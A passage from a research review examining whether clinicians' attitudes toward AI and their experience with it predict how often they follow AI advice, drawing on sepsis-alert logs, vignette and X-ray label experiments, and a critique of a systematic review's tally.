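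Research on the technology acceptance model provides more direct evidence. *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance* (Sharma, Yetton and Crawford, 2009) examined why some studies find a much stronger correlation between perceived usefulness and use than others. It attributed over 56% of the variance in these correlations to differences in how the studies measured perceived usefulness and use. The correlation is more open to inflation when people rate their own use than when their use is recorded objectively.

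Even without any inflation, a correlation of 0.33 between attitude and trust would imply only a small effect on behaviour. Among Küper's dermatologists, trust correlated about 0.24 with the weight of advice. If attitude affected uptake only through trust, the correlation between attitude and uptake would be:

0.33 × 0.24 ≈ 0.08

A study would need about 1,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The correlation is close to what Nagendran and colleagues found among intensive care doctors, but this could be a coincidence because the figures come from different clinicians and tasks.

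### Accepting an imagined tool

Surveys of acceptance and intention have the same weakness, because researchers ask clinicians what they would do instead of observing what they do. Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, surveyed 319 gastroenterologists and surgeons in the Asia-Pacific region. The doctors imagined a colleague describing three uses of AI: finding bowel polyps, classifying them and helping to remove them. For each use, they rated whether they would accept it and whether they would be ready to try it. They also rated their attitude toward AI in patient care on pairs of words such as "frightening" and "reassuring".

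Attitude was by far the strongest predictor of acceptance. It explained about 28% of the variance that remained after accounting for experience and perceived risk, compared with 1.5% for years of experience. Average acceptance on the seven-point scale was 5.4 for both finding and classifying polyps, and 5.2 for removing them. These uses carry very different risks, so the similar ratings suggest that many doctors were expressing a general view of AI rather than judging each tool.

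Researchers also differ on which survey questions measure trust and which measure acceptance. In *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists’ acceptance*, Schulz, Lwin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 clinicians using similar scenarios and found a correlation of 0.80 between believing a colleague's story about successful AI and accepting the AI. Their acceptance score included a question about whether an algorithm can sometimes perform better than humans, while the 2025 survey counted almost the same question toward trust. A high correlation between belief, trust and acceptance is therefore not surprising, and it does not show that one leads to another.

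Acceptance surveys can show whether doctors would welcome a tool and what worries them about it, but these two had no question about what doctors would do if the AI contradicted them.

Characteristics such as experience may relate differently to accepting AI than to following its advice. More experienced gastroenterologists had more positive attitudes toward AI and accepted it slightly more, whereas the more experienced dermatologists in Küper's experiment relied on its advice less. This may only reflect a difference between the specialties, but a hospital that used an acceptance survey to predict who would follow AI advice could easily pick the wrong doctors.

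### Trust ratings beside actual decisions

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a small pilot experiment that recorded both stated trust and behaviour for every AI recommendation. The participants were 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each read 21 short cases with AI recommendations, of which ten were correct and 11 deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these ratings. Participants then learned whether the AI had been right, and won or lost ten points depending on their decision.

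| AI recommendation | Accepted | Accepted, leaving out missing decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 568 of 680 (84%) | 568 of 654 (87%) |
| Wrong | 374 of 748 (50%) | 374 of 724 (52%) |

*The middle column counts 50 missing decisions as rejections. All 50 came from the group with a 45-second limit for each case.*

Trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjusting for perceived difficulty and other characteristics. On average, participants therefore noticed a problem with the wrong advice, but they still accepted half of it. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in wrong advice does not necessarily mean that people will reject it.

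Participants' decisions seem to have distinguished correct from wrong advice better than their trust ratings did, so these results do not show that they distrusted the advice and accepted it anyway. Trust in correct and wrong advice differed by about 0.42 standard deviations. If participants had accepted every recommendation above some fixed level of trust, and the scores followed a normal curve, that difference would have lowered acceptance from 84% for correct advice to about 71% for wrong advice, but it fell to 50%. The calculation is rough, partly because a fifth of the trust scores were at the top or bottom of the scale.

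The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, where trust and behaviour matched fairly well. Average trust was about 3.6, a little below the scale's midpoint of 4, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted the advice.

But averages cannot show whether the people who trusted a recommendation were the ones who accepted it. The researchers could have tested this with their almost 1,400 pairs of ratings and decisions, but they report no such test. The ratings and decisions would almost certainly agree to some extent, because participants rated how likely they were to act on a recommendation just after deciding whether to accept it.

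Participants who had earlier expressed a stronger wish to use AI in their practice gave higher trust ratings, by 0.39 points for each point on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.67). General trust in AI was not clearly associated with these ratings (0.07, −0.11 to 0.26), even though it was measured with nearly the same three questions as trust in each recommendation. So people's answers to similar questions do not always correlate, although the analysis adjusted for the wish to use AI, which probably overlaps with general trust.

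Neither of these earlier views clearly affected how much participants' trust fell when the advice was wrong. Participants who were keen to use AI seem to have trusted it more in general, without being noticeably better or worse at spotting its errors. Küper found a similar pattern among dermatologists who tended to be trusting.

Choudhury and colleagues also asked whether participants had used AI in medical practice in the last six months, and 32 of the 68 had. The article does not report how often users and non-users accepted wrong advice, a comparison that would directly test whether experience affects overreliance. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about seven percentage points if every decision were independent, and larger after accounting for the fact that each person judged 11 wrong recommendations.

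The 50% acceptance rate may not apply to other settings. ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as its reference, and nurses do not usually make such diagnoses alone. The AI was also wrong more often than right, which would be unusual for a tool in clinical use.

### Openness before and after an hour with a tool

Clinicians' attitudes may affect how they respond to a tool, and using the tool may also change those attitudes. In Everett and colleagues' trial of a GPT-4 diagnostic assistant, 91% of the 70 physicians agreed beforehand that they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning. After a session of about an hour, 99% agreed (p = 0.011).

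These percentages correspond to 64 physicians before and 69 after. If five physicians switched to agreeing and none switched the other way, an exact test of those changes alone would give a p-value of about 0.06. The reported p-value probably comes from the full rating scale, which also includes changes such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

The physicians gave their second answers after using the tool, so the before-and-after design gets the order of events right. Existing enthusiasm cannot by itself explain why the same people became more open. But both groups used the AI, so no comparison group answered twice without it. The same member of the research team ran every session, demonstrated the tool and offered help, and physicians may have wanted to be polite about the tool. Some low first answers may also have risen because of regression to the mean. A group that solved the cases with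 conventional resources and answered the same question twice would help separate these explanations from the effect of the AI.

The trial provides little evidence about sceptics, because only six physicians did not agree at the start that they were open to AI. Everett and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI probably already like it. Openness also varied too little to predict much about who followed the advice. Physicians took the second survey at the end of the session, so the change may not have lasted.

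A bad experience could have the opposite effect. Everett and colleagues' assistant improved the physicians' scores, whereas the AI in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot was wrong in 11 of 21 cases, and participants learned about each error. Trust fell in one of the pilot's two sets of cases but not in the other. The fall was about 0.056 points per case, or 1.1 points from the first case to the last, after adjusting for whether each recommendation was correct. The amount someone has used AI is therefore an incomplete measure of their experience unless researchers also know how well it worked.

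### Physicians who have already used AI at work

*Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 445 physicians with intensive care experience, 102 (23%) of whom said they had knowingly used AI professionally. Users' attitudes were 0.32 standard deviations more positive, or about 0.23 points on a five-point scale, on ATTARI-12, a general questionnaire with 12 statements about AI. The two groups still overlapped considerably, since a randomly chosen user would be more positive than a randomly chosen non-user about 59% of the time.

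The survey asked about attitude and past use at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Physicians may have come to like AI by using it, or those who liked it may have been more likely to try it. If 30% of the more positive half of physicians had tried AI at work, compared with 16% of the less positive half, users would be about a third of a standard deviation more positive than non-users, even if using AI had changed nobody's mind. Good digital systems at some hospitals may also have made physicians both more likely to use AI and more favourable toward it.

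The questionnaire also makes a link between attitudes and prior use more likely. ATTARI-12 includes statements such as "I want to use technologies that rely on AI", so a high score partly reflects willingness to use AI. Physicians who are willing to use AI would be more likely to have tried it.

Giebel and colleagues leave the direction of causation open and call for studies that follow physicians over time. Only 8.3% of the physicians they contacted returned the questionnaire, and those in the analysis were unusually senior, with 79% over 50 and 92% in leading positions. Senior physicians may have more say in which tools their departments buy, which would make it easier to act on their enthusiasm. Attitude might have less influence on use among junior doctors, who more often have to use whatever the hospital provides.

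## Hospital staff responding to a sepsis alert over two years

Experience of AI at work can also mean repeated use of one tool. Hospital software logs such use automatically, and one of the largest sets of logs is from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), an AI alert for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins University. The logs cover five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, DC area. Each hospital's logs start on a different date between April 2018 and May 2019, and all run to March 2020.

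TREWS uses each patient's test results, vital signs, notes and medical history to estimate the risk of sepsis. When the risk is high enough, an icon appears beside the patient's name in the electronic record, without interrupting anyone's work. A provider (a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner) can open the alert to see the measurements behind it, with the most important ones starred. The program then prompts the provider for an evaluation. The provider can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, pause it until more information arrives, or ignore the prompt.

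### Answering an alert and agreeing with it

TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and 1,965 providers evaluated at least one. Providers entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022). That response rate is high, since clinicians respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts from most such systems.

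The researchers call this adoption, but it measures whether providers responded to alerts, regardless of whether they agreed with them. A provider who dismissed every alert within minutes would count as fully adopting the system. Providers confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Confirming an alert is closer to what this report calls uptake. Providers confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients whom the researchers later identified as having sepsis (5,388 of 7,603). For other patients, they confirmed about 25%, as calculated from the published counts (5,256 of 20,640). Providers could evidently tell many true alerts from false ones, but the gap probably somewhat overstates their ability to do so, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders that indicate a suspected infection. A provider who has just confirmed an alert is likely to place such orders.

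### Recent use and the next alert

In a separate 2022 article in *Nature Medicine*, the same team examined what predicted a provider's response. They studied 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours of it. A provider counted as experienced with TREWS if they had evaluated another alert in the previous 30 days.

| Circumstance | Evaluating the alert within three hours | Dismissing the alert for a patient with sepsis |
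|---|---|---|
| Provider evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19 to 1.26) | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.73) |
| Provider works in the emergency department | 1.22 (1.14 to 1.32) | 0.47 (0.40 to 0.54) |
| Unit had many alerts in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| Patient lacks key sepsis symptoms | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.03) | 1.28 (1.06 to 1.45) |

*Each figure is an adjusted risk ratio with its 95% confidence interval. A ratio of 1.22 means 22% more likely, and 0.66 means 34% less likely.*

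Providers evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours. A ratio of 1.22 would fit, for example, a rate of 70% among providers without recent experience and 85% among those with it. For dismissals, the team included only patients who later received a substantial course of antibiotics and whose alert was evaluated on time. Providers dismissed 29% of those alerts, so the ratio of 0.66 would fit rates of about 38% without recent experience and 25% with it. These differences are large compared with the weak links between general attitudes and uptake among intensive care doctors.

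Recent users may have dismissed fewer true cases because they had become better at recognising sepsis, or because, like Küper's more trusting dermatologists, they accepted more advice of every kind, including false alerts. The TREWS team did not report how experience related to false alerts, and acknowledged that they could not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

### Learning, willingness and the emergency department

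The most obvious explanation is that providers come to trust TREWS by using it, which is called learned trust. A provider who sees that its alerts are often right and finds the page quick to use will answer the next alert sooner.

Dispositional trust could produce the same association without any learning. Suppose 100 willing providers each answer 95% of alerts and 100 reluctant ones each answer 65%, and that these rates never change. Each provider gets one alert last month and one this month. Last month, 95 willing and 65 reluctant providers answered, so 160 now count as experienced. This month, that group answers 83% of its alerts, while the other 40 providers answer 69%:

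(95 × 0.95 + 65 × 0.65) / 160 ≈ 0.83

(5 × 0.95 + 35 × 0.65) / 40 ≈ 0.69

The ratio is 1.20, almost the same as the real one, although nobody in the example learned anything. The problem is that the researchers used an earlier answer to predict a later one, and people who tend to answer will do so both times.

A third possibility is that more experienced providers are more likely to respond because more of them work in the emergency department. Most first alerts appear there, so its staff see more of them. They also have other reasons to respond, since they know less about each patient, have a heavy workload and follow standard procedures for sepsis. Adjusting for the department, along with the patient's condition and the time of day, reduced the ratio for experience only from 1.25 to 1.22. The department therefore explains little of the association, although a yes-or-no variable doesn't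 show how many alerts each provider received there.

That gap matters because the average provider rarely received an alert. The 28,243 evaluations come to about 14 per provider over 11 to 24 months, or roughly one a month. Many providers must have counted as inexperienced simply because they had not yet received an alert, and a provider who had ignored ten alerts would be in the same group.

The team had no information about providers' attitudes toward decision support, so they could not compare equally willing people with different amounts of experience. Even without that information, comparing each provider's early responses with their own later ones would remove the effect of stable differences in willingness. The published analysis compares different providers with each other, so it shows that recent use of TREWS predicts response to the next alert, but not that more practice would make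 a reluctant provider respond.

### What 20 users learned from the alert

Interviews give some direct evidence of learning. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. Few understood how it worked. Some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. The clinicians said they had learned how TREWS behaved by watching it with different kinds of patients, and most did not think that understanding its calculations better would change their decisions.

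Experience with the previous alert also affected their views. It was often wrong and kept reappearing for the same patient, even after a physician had ruled out sepsis. All 20 preferred TREWS to it. Bad experience with one tool can therefore make clinicians more favorable to a better one, though it could equally make them wary of the next alert before they have tried it.

The hospital's version of TREWS alerted clinicians only after signs of organ damage appeared, so they could usually check an alert at the bedside. They could therefore learn when the system was right, which Küper's dermatologists could not do until the experiment was over. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some clinicians suggested trial evidence. Others said they would need to see patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

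Trust also came from sources other than direct experience. Many began using TREWS because a colleague or head of department recommended it, and clinicians valued being able to question the developers and suggest changes. The interviews cannot separate these influences, and they probably overrepresent satisfied users because people who had given up on the tool were not eligible. Henry and colleagues also did not compare what clinicians said with their recorded responses to alerts. The interviewers asked about AI use outside medicine, but the article does not report the answers, which might have shown whether everyday experience with AI affected how people approached TREWS.

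### How uptake changes after launch

*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) grouped 67 hospital studies by how long the tool had been in use. Lack of skill was a common barrier in the first six months and became less prominent later in the first year. Two to five years after launch, clinicians often weighed recommendations against their own judgement and rejected those that did not fit. This suggests that clinicians become more selective with practice rather than simply more accepting.

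The review does not show whether uptake usually rises or falls, because Newton and colleagues collected reasons for using tools, not rates of use. It also compares different tools at different ages, and those still running after five years are presumably the ones hospitals found worth keeping. Only 15 of the 67 studies clearly involved AI. Newton and colleagues had to exclude another 196 papers that did not state how long after launch the researchers collected their data.

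A newer study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), followed clinicians' responses from the first day. It tested a tool that checked clinicians' notes during visits to 15 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. When the tool detected a serious problem, it showed a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then disregard. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others, it ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could count visits that ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups.

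At the start, that happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians could not choose which group they were in, so self-selection does not explain this gap, though it might explain the TREWS result. However, Penda made the improvements close together, so the study cannot show how much practice alone contributed. Results from the first month suggest that practice does not achieve much when the tool is slow and clinicians get little coaching.

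Part of the fall also came from clinicians needing less advice. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert dropped from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but hardly changed in the other group. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some of the omissions that triggered alerts.

The improvement was uneven. By the end, the most responsive tenth of clinicians left almost no red alerts unresolved, while the rate of unresolved alerts among the least responsive tenth had begun to rise again. The researchers suspect that this group was generally disengaged. Fewer than 60 clinicians used the tool, so the group was only about six people, and they may not have been the same people each week.

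Full acceptance remained uncommon in a later trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran at Penda's clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice completely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These figures cover a single period, so they do not show whether responses were still improving.

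Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed American radiologists and found that acceptance rose by the second year and then levelled off. Together with the Kenyan results, this suggests that uptake can rise when a tool works well and its users get support, but two deployments are too few to show that it usually does.

### False alarms and repeated alerts

Uptake can also fall, and frequent false alarms are a likely cause. A widely used sepsis alert from the records company Epic missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic alerts in 2023. That is far below the 89% for TREWS, but the two systems also differed in their design, how hospitals introduced them and the work they created, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

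In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, interviews before and during the introduction of a tool show that trainees' cautious trust in it faded with experience. One trainee said beforehand that it would be almost negligent not to look at the AI's output, but once the tool was in use, trainees complained of false positives, too much output and missed findings. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they had learned which findings their tool often got wrong, and checked those more carefully while moving faster through the rest. More experience with a tool can therefore lower uptake overall or only where the tool is weak, and the second is much better for patients.

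Clinicians may also stop responding because they receive too many alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied older, rule-based reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and those who received more repeats for the same patient also accepted fewer. Yet acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so responses can decline over time but don't always. TREWS showed a smaller effect of alert volume, with providers 6% less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had recently had many.

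Ignoring alerts can become a habit. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* recalled reading alerts at first and later clicking through them automatically. Clinicians who do this have plenty of experience with the tool but no longer learn from it. Some staff broke the habit after changing roles or making a mistake.

### Using a tool less after learning from it

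Clinicians can use a tool less for reasons other than distrust. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Sperber, 2026) describes workshops with staff at Duke University Hospital, where use of a score predicting which patients would soon return to hospital had declined. Training had lapsed, staff had left, and those who remained rarely saw whether the score had helped, because many patients who came back were treated by another team.

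Case managers gave a more encouraging reason. A red score had at first prompted them to ask a patient more questions, but they had learned which patients needed the extra questions and no longer relied on the colour. Family doctors in *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing* said much the same about a program, not based on AI, that helped them take patients off unnecessary stomach medicines. These clinicians would count as inexperienced by the 30-day measure used for TREWS, even though the tools had changed how they worked.

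## Why the studies reach different answers

Hospital staff who have recently answered a sepsis alert are more likely to answer the next one, but intensive care doctors who like AI end up hardly closer to its suggested doses than doctors who don't. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different predictors and outcomes, often at different times.

| Study | Predictor | When measured | Outcome | Clinicians | Result |
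|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Enthusiasm for AI | Before the cases | Distance from the AI's dose | 86 | r about −0.08 for both drugs, not significant |
| Küper | Propensity to trust technology | Very probably after the cases | Weight of advice | 223 | 0.024 higher per point, through trust |
| Yu and colleagues | Earlier use of AI tools | After the cases | Change in accuracy with AI | 136 | No significant difference |
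| Jacobs and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity with machine learning | In the same survey | Choosing the recommended drug | 220 | 34% of the time among the least familiar, 5% among the most familiar |
| Frank and colleagues | General attitude toward AI | Before the cases | Stated trust in the tool | 220 | r = 0.33 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Wish to use AI in practice | Before the cases | Stated trust in each recommendation | 68 | 0.39 points higher per point |
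| Henry and colleagues' team | Answering another alert in the past 30 days | Logged automatically | Dismissing an alert for a patient with sepsis | 1,965 | 34% less likely |

*The 1,965 are all the providers who evaluated at least one alert.*

Clinicians' general attitudes toward AI were clearly linked to what they said about a tool, but only slightly or not at all to what they did. Jacobs and colleagues found the largest difference in behaviour, but the participants most familiar with AI in their study may not have been paying attention.

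### How a review arrived at ten out of eleven

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reach a much more confident conclusion in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They searched for research published up to May 2025 and found 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. They say that 11 of these assessed the attitudes clinicians held before using the tool, and that in ten of the 11, those attitudes guided whether clinicians accepted the advice. They call this one of their most robust findings.

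Their results support a much lower count. In two of the studies they name (Küper's, and one by Li, Li and Zhang), people with negative attitudes agreed with AI less often. In two others, people accepted advice more often when told that it came from a human. One study, by Nagendran and colleagues, found no effect. They also mention that people with more trust in technology agreed with AI more often, but this result comes from Küper's study too. They give no result on attitudes for the other six studies. They probably reached ten by subtracting the one null result from 11, which would count those six as support.

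Several of the 11 studies did not measure attitudes toward AI. Jackson and colleagues list five that measured participants' confidence in their own ability, and for four of those they list no other measure. Another three inferred attitudes from how people responded to advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. That leaves four studies: Küper; Nagendran and colleagues; a triage experiment in Vienna; and Li, Li and Zhang (2025), which used mixed methods to study why physicians do not comply with AI-aided diagnosis. The review gives the direction of Li, Li and Zhang's result but not its size, so the link could be anywhere from trivial to strong.

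### Identical advice with a human or an AI label

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 internists and emergency physicians to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told each physician, at random, that it came from either an AI model or an experienced radiologist.

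Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy among radiologists or the other physicians. Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct. With wrong advice, it was about 40 percentage points lower among radiologists and 38 points lower among the other physicians.

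The experiment found no effect of the label on physicians' decisions. The researchers also asked about attitudes toward AI, but neither these nor any other characteristic they measured predicted which physicians followed wrong advice. The experiment is still one of the six studies that the count of ten seems to include as support.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same eight patients two years later with 223 physicians. This time all the advice was correct, and half of it came with arrows on the X-ray. A diagnosis therefore counted as accurate whenever it agreed with the advice, so accuracy in this experiment measures uptake.

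Jackson and colleagues cite this experiment as one where physicians preferred human advice, but the result was the reverse. Without arrows, the odds of accepting the advice were 2.1 times as high when it carried the AI label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). With arrows, the ratio was about 1.2 (2.10 × 0.57). The evidence for a preference for AI is not strong, because the difference was only three to four percentage points in each specialty and significant in neither. According to the abstract, physicians also rated AI advice higher, but the difference was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.77).

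The attitude questionnaire had three statements, which said that AI will make most people's lives better, that it is dangerous to society, and that it threatens the respondent's career. Each additional point on this scale was associated with an odds ratio of 0.99 (0.78 to 1.26) for accepting the advice, which is almost no effect. However, about half of the physicians in this analysis believed that the advice came from a human. If attitude toward AI affected only the other half, the analysis would show roughly half the effect, so the true odds ratio for AI advice could be as high as about 1.6.

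In Gaube and colleagues' study, physicians who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to accept advice, with an odds ratio of 1.34 per point (1.01 to 1.77). Jacobs and colleagues found the opposite among clinicians choosing antidepressants. But Gaube and colleagues' analysis includes advice labelled as coming from a human, so physicians who know more about AI may simply have been better at recognising a correct diagnosis.

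The third label study, *Biases Affecting Human Decision Making in AI-Supported Second Opinion Settings* (Cabitza, 2019), involved more than 70 doctors giving second opinions. It found "a sort of 'prejudice against the machine'", which varied with the respondent's profile.

### Why a label effect does not measure anyone's attitude

A label experiment compares the average responses of two groups, so it cannot show whether people who dislike AI follow it less. Suppose half of all doctors accept AI advice 10 percentage points less often than human advice, and the other half accept it 10 points more often. The average effect of the label would be zero, although attitudes might explain much of the difference between the two halves. If instead every doctor accepted AI advice five points less often, the label would have an effect, but there would be no difference between doctors for attitude to explain.

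The label "Dr. Johnson" also implies a colleague who can be questioned or who shares responsibility. A physician might prefer Dr. Johnson's advice for those reasons, without having any particular opinion of AI.

To learn about individual attitudes from such an experiment, researchers would have to test whether the label made more difference to people who disliked AI. Neither X-ray article reports this test. The researchers also could not calculate the label's effect on each physician, because each physician saw only one label. Gaube and colleagues chose this design because physicians who saw both labels might have adjusted their ratings to match their opinion of AI.

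### Trust asked afterwards, and confidence in one's own judgement

The strongest correlation between trust in the software and use of its advice came from an experiment in Vienna. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians to estimate the chance of survival of 59 critically ill patients, before and after seeing an estimate that they believed came from AI. The median weight of advice was 0.33, meaning that the physicians typically moved about a third of the way toward the estimate they were shown. Those who trusted the software more moved further (r = 0.56).

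The physicians rated their trust only after judging all 59 patients, and the opening questionnaire covered triage, not AI, so this finding is not evidence about baseline attitudes. As in Küper's experiment, reported trust may have resulted from following the advice. The physicians were very good at judging how much the software had influenced them, as their estimates correlated 0.81 with the weight of advice.

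The same experiment also suggests that physicians can trust an AI system more without following its advice more. The physicians believed they were working with two AI systems, one of which explained its estimates. Months later, the researchers asked them to recall how much they had trusted each. The median rating was 7 out of 10 for the system with explanations and 4 for the other, but the weight of advice was 0.31 with explanations and 0.35 without. Because of the delay, the ratings may not match what the physicians felt during the experiment.

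Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, did ask their 50 British general practitioners (GPs) about trust beforehand, using three questions about new medical devices. The GPs then diagnosed ten skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. For the two lesions the AI got wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%, so the GPs gave up at least half of their correct answers, compared with 14% for Küper's dermatologists.

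Only five of the 50 GPs were classed as able to resist the wrong diagnoses. They used a dermatoscope (a magnifier for examining skin) more regularly than the others and were more confident in dermatology. Predisposition to trust showed only "moderate tendencies". With five people in one group, the comparison could have missed a fairly strong effect of trust, but it does not support the claim that attitudes predict whether clinicians follow AI advice.

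Jackson and colleagues also describe two studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer: a 2020 study of skin cancer by Tschandl and colleagues and a 2024 study of ear, nose and throat doctors by Chen and colleagues. This pattern may not reflect the clinicians' attitudes toward AI, since an unsure doctor might take advice from anyone. Confidence can also change from one patient to the next, unlike a general attitude.

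With these details, the 11 studies look quite different:

| Study | What it measured | Link with following AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and Zhang | Trust in AI | Negative attitudes went with less agreement |
| Küper | Propensity to trust technology | Small positive link |
| Laxar and colleagues | Trust in the software, asked afterwards | Strong positive link |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Enthusiasm for AI, asked before | No clear link |
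| Micocci and colleagues | Trust in new devices, asked before; confidence in dermatology | Weak for trust; confident GPs resisted wrong advice better |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | Label; attitude toward AI, asked afterwards | None for either |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023) | Label; attitude toward AI, asked afterwards | AI label accepted somewhat more; none for attitude |
| Cabitza | Label | Average preference for human advice |
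| Tschandl and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Confidence | Less confident clinicians switched more |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022) | Confidence | The review gives no result for confidence |

Seven of the 11 studies surveyed participants about their attitude toward AI or new technology, or their trust in it. Three found that more positive attitudes or greater trust went with more uptake of AI advice, and four found little or no link. Laxar and colleagues asked these questions after giving the advice, and Küper very probably did too. Nagendran and colleagues and Micocci and colleagues asked beforehand, and neither team found a clear link.

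Jackson and colleagues add that no study tested whether baseline attitudes affect performance. Both X-ray experiments came close, because they controlled for attitude when analysing accuracy and found no link between the two, but they measured attitude only after participants had finished the cases.

### Which explanations the evidence supports

The best-supported explanation for the conflicting results is that researchers sometimes measured what clinicians said about AI advice and sometimes whether they followed it. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, labeling advice as coming from AI lowered radiologists' ratings of it but did not change their diagnoses. In the 2023 experiment, physicians who liked AI more rated the advice slightly higher (0.13 points for each point on the attitude scale) but did not accept it more often.

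That last contrast is uncertain, because attitude could have had nearly the same small effect on ratings and acceptance. Each point of attitude was associated with a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations in ratings, and the confidence interval for acceptance extends to about 0.10 standard deviations per point.

There is also good evidence that whether physicians follow AI advice depends more on the case than on the physician. In Gaube and colleagues' 2023 analysis, the variance between cases in accepting the advice was 1.8 times the variance between physicians. When physicians rated the advice's quality, however, the variance between physicians was 2.6 times the variance between cases. Physicians' personal characteristics could therefore explain more of the variation in ratings than in acceptance. Both ratios are rough because the analysis covered only six cases.

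The 2021 experiment points the same way. Gaube and colleagues describe wide differences between individuals, since some physicians followed both pieces of wrong advice and others rejected both. But chance alone would produce much of that pattern. Among the radiologists, 38 followed both, 39 rejected both and 61 followed one. If every radiologist had simply had a 50% chance of following each piece of wrong advice, the expected numbers would be about 34, 35 and 69. The correlation between a radiologist's two decisions was therefore only about:

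1 − 61/69 ≈ 0.12

The same calculation gives 0.13 for the other physicians. So whether a physician had followed one wrong suggestion was a poor predictor of whether they would follow another, and a questionnaire about AI in general was unlikely to predict this any better. The X-rays also differed a great deal, and wrong advice did the most damage when the problem lay in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

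Small samples explain much of the disagreement about whether a link exists. Suppose the true correlation between attitude and uptake is 0.1. A study with 86 participants, the median in Jackson and colleagues' review, would find a significant result about 15% of the time, and one with 223 participants about 32% of the time. Such a weak link would therefore produce a few positive results and more null ones. With 32 participants, as in Vienna, a correlation has to be at least 0.35 to be significant, so any significant correlation in a study that small will be large.

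Choudhury and colleagues' pilot shows how different answers can arise within one project. They gave two groups of 34 clinicians different series of cases. The wish to use AI was significantly linked with stated trust in one group (0.62 points per point, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.03) but not in the other (0.24, −0.16 to 0.63). The two estimates do not differ significantly from each other, although the findings would look contradictory if published separately.

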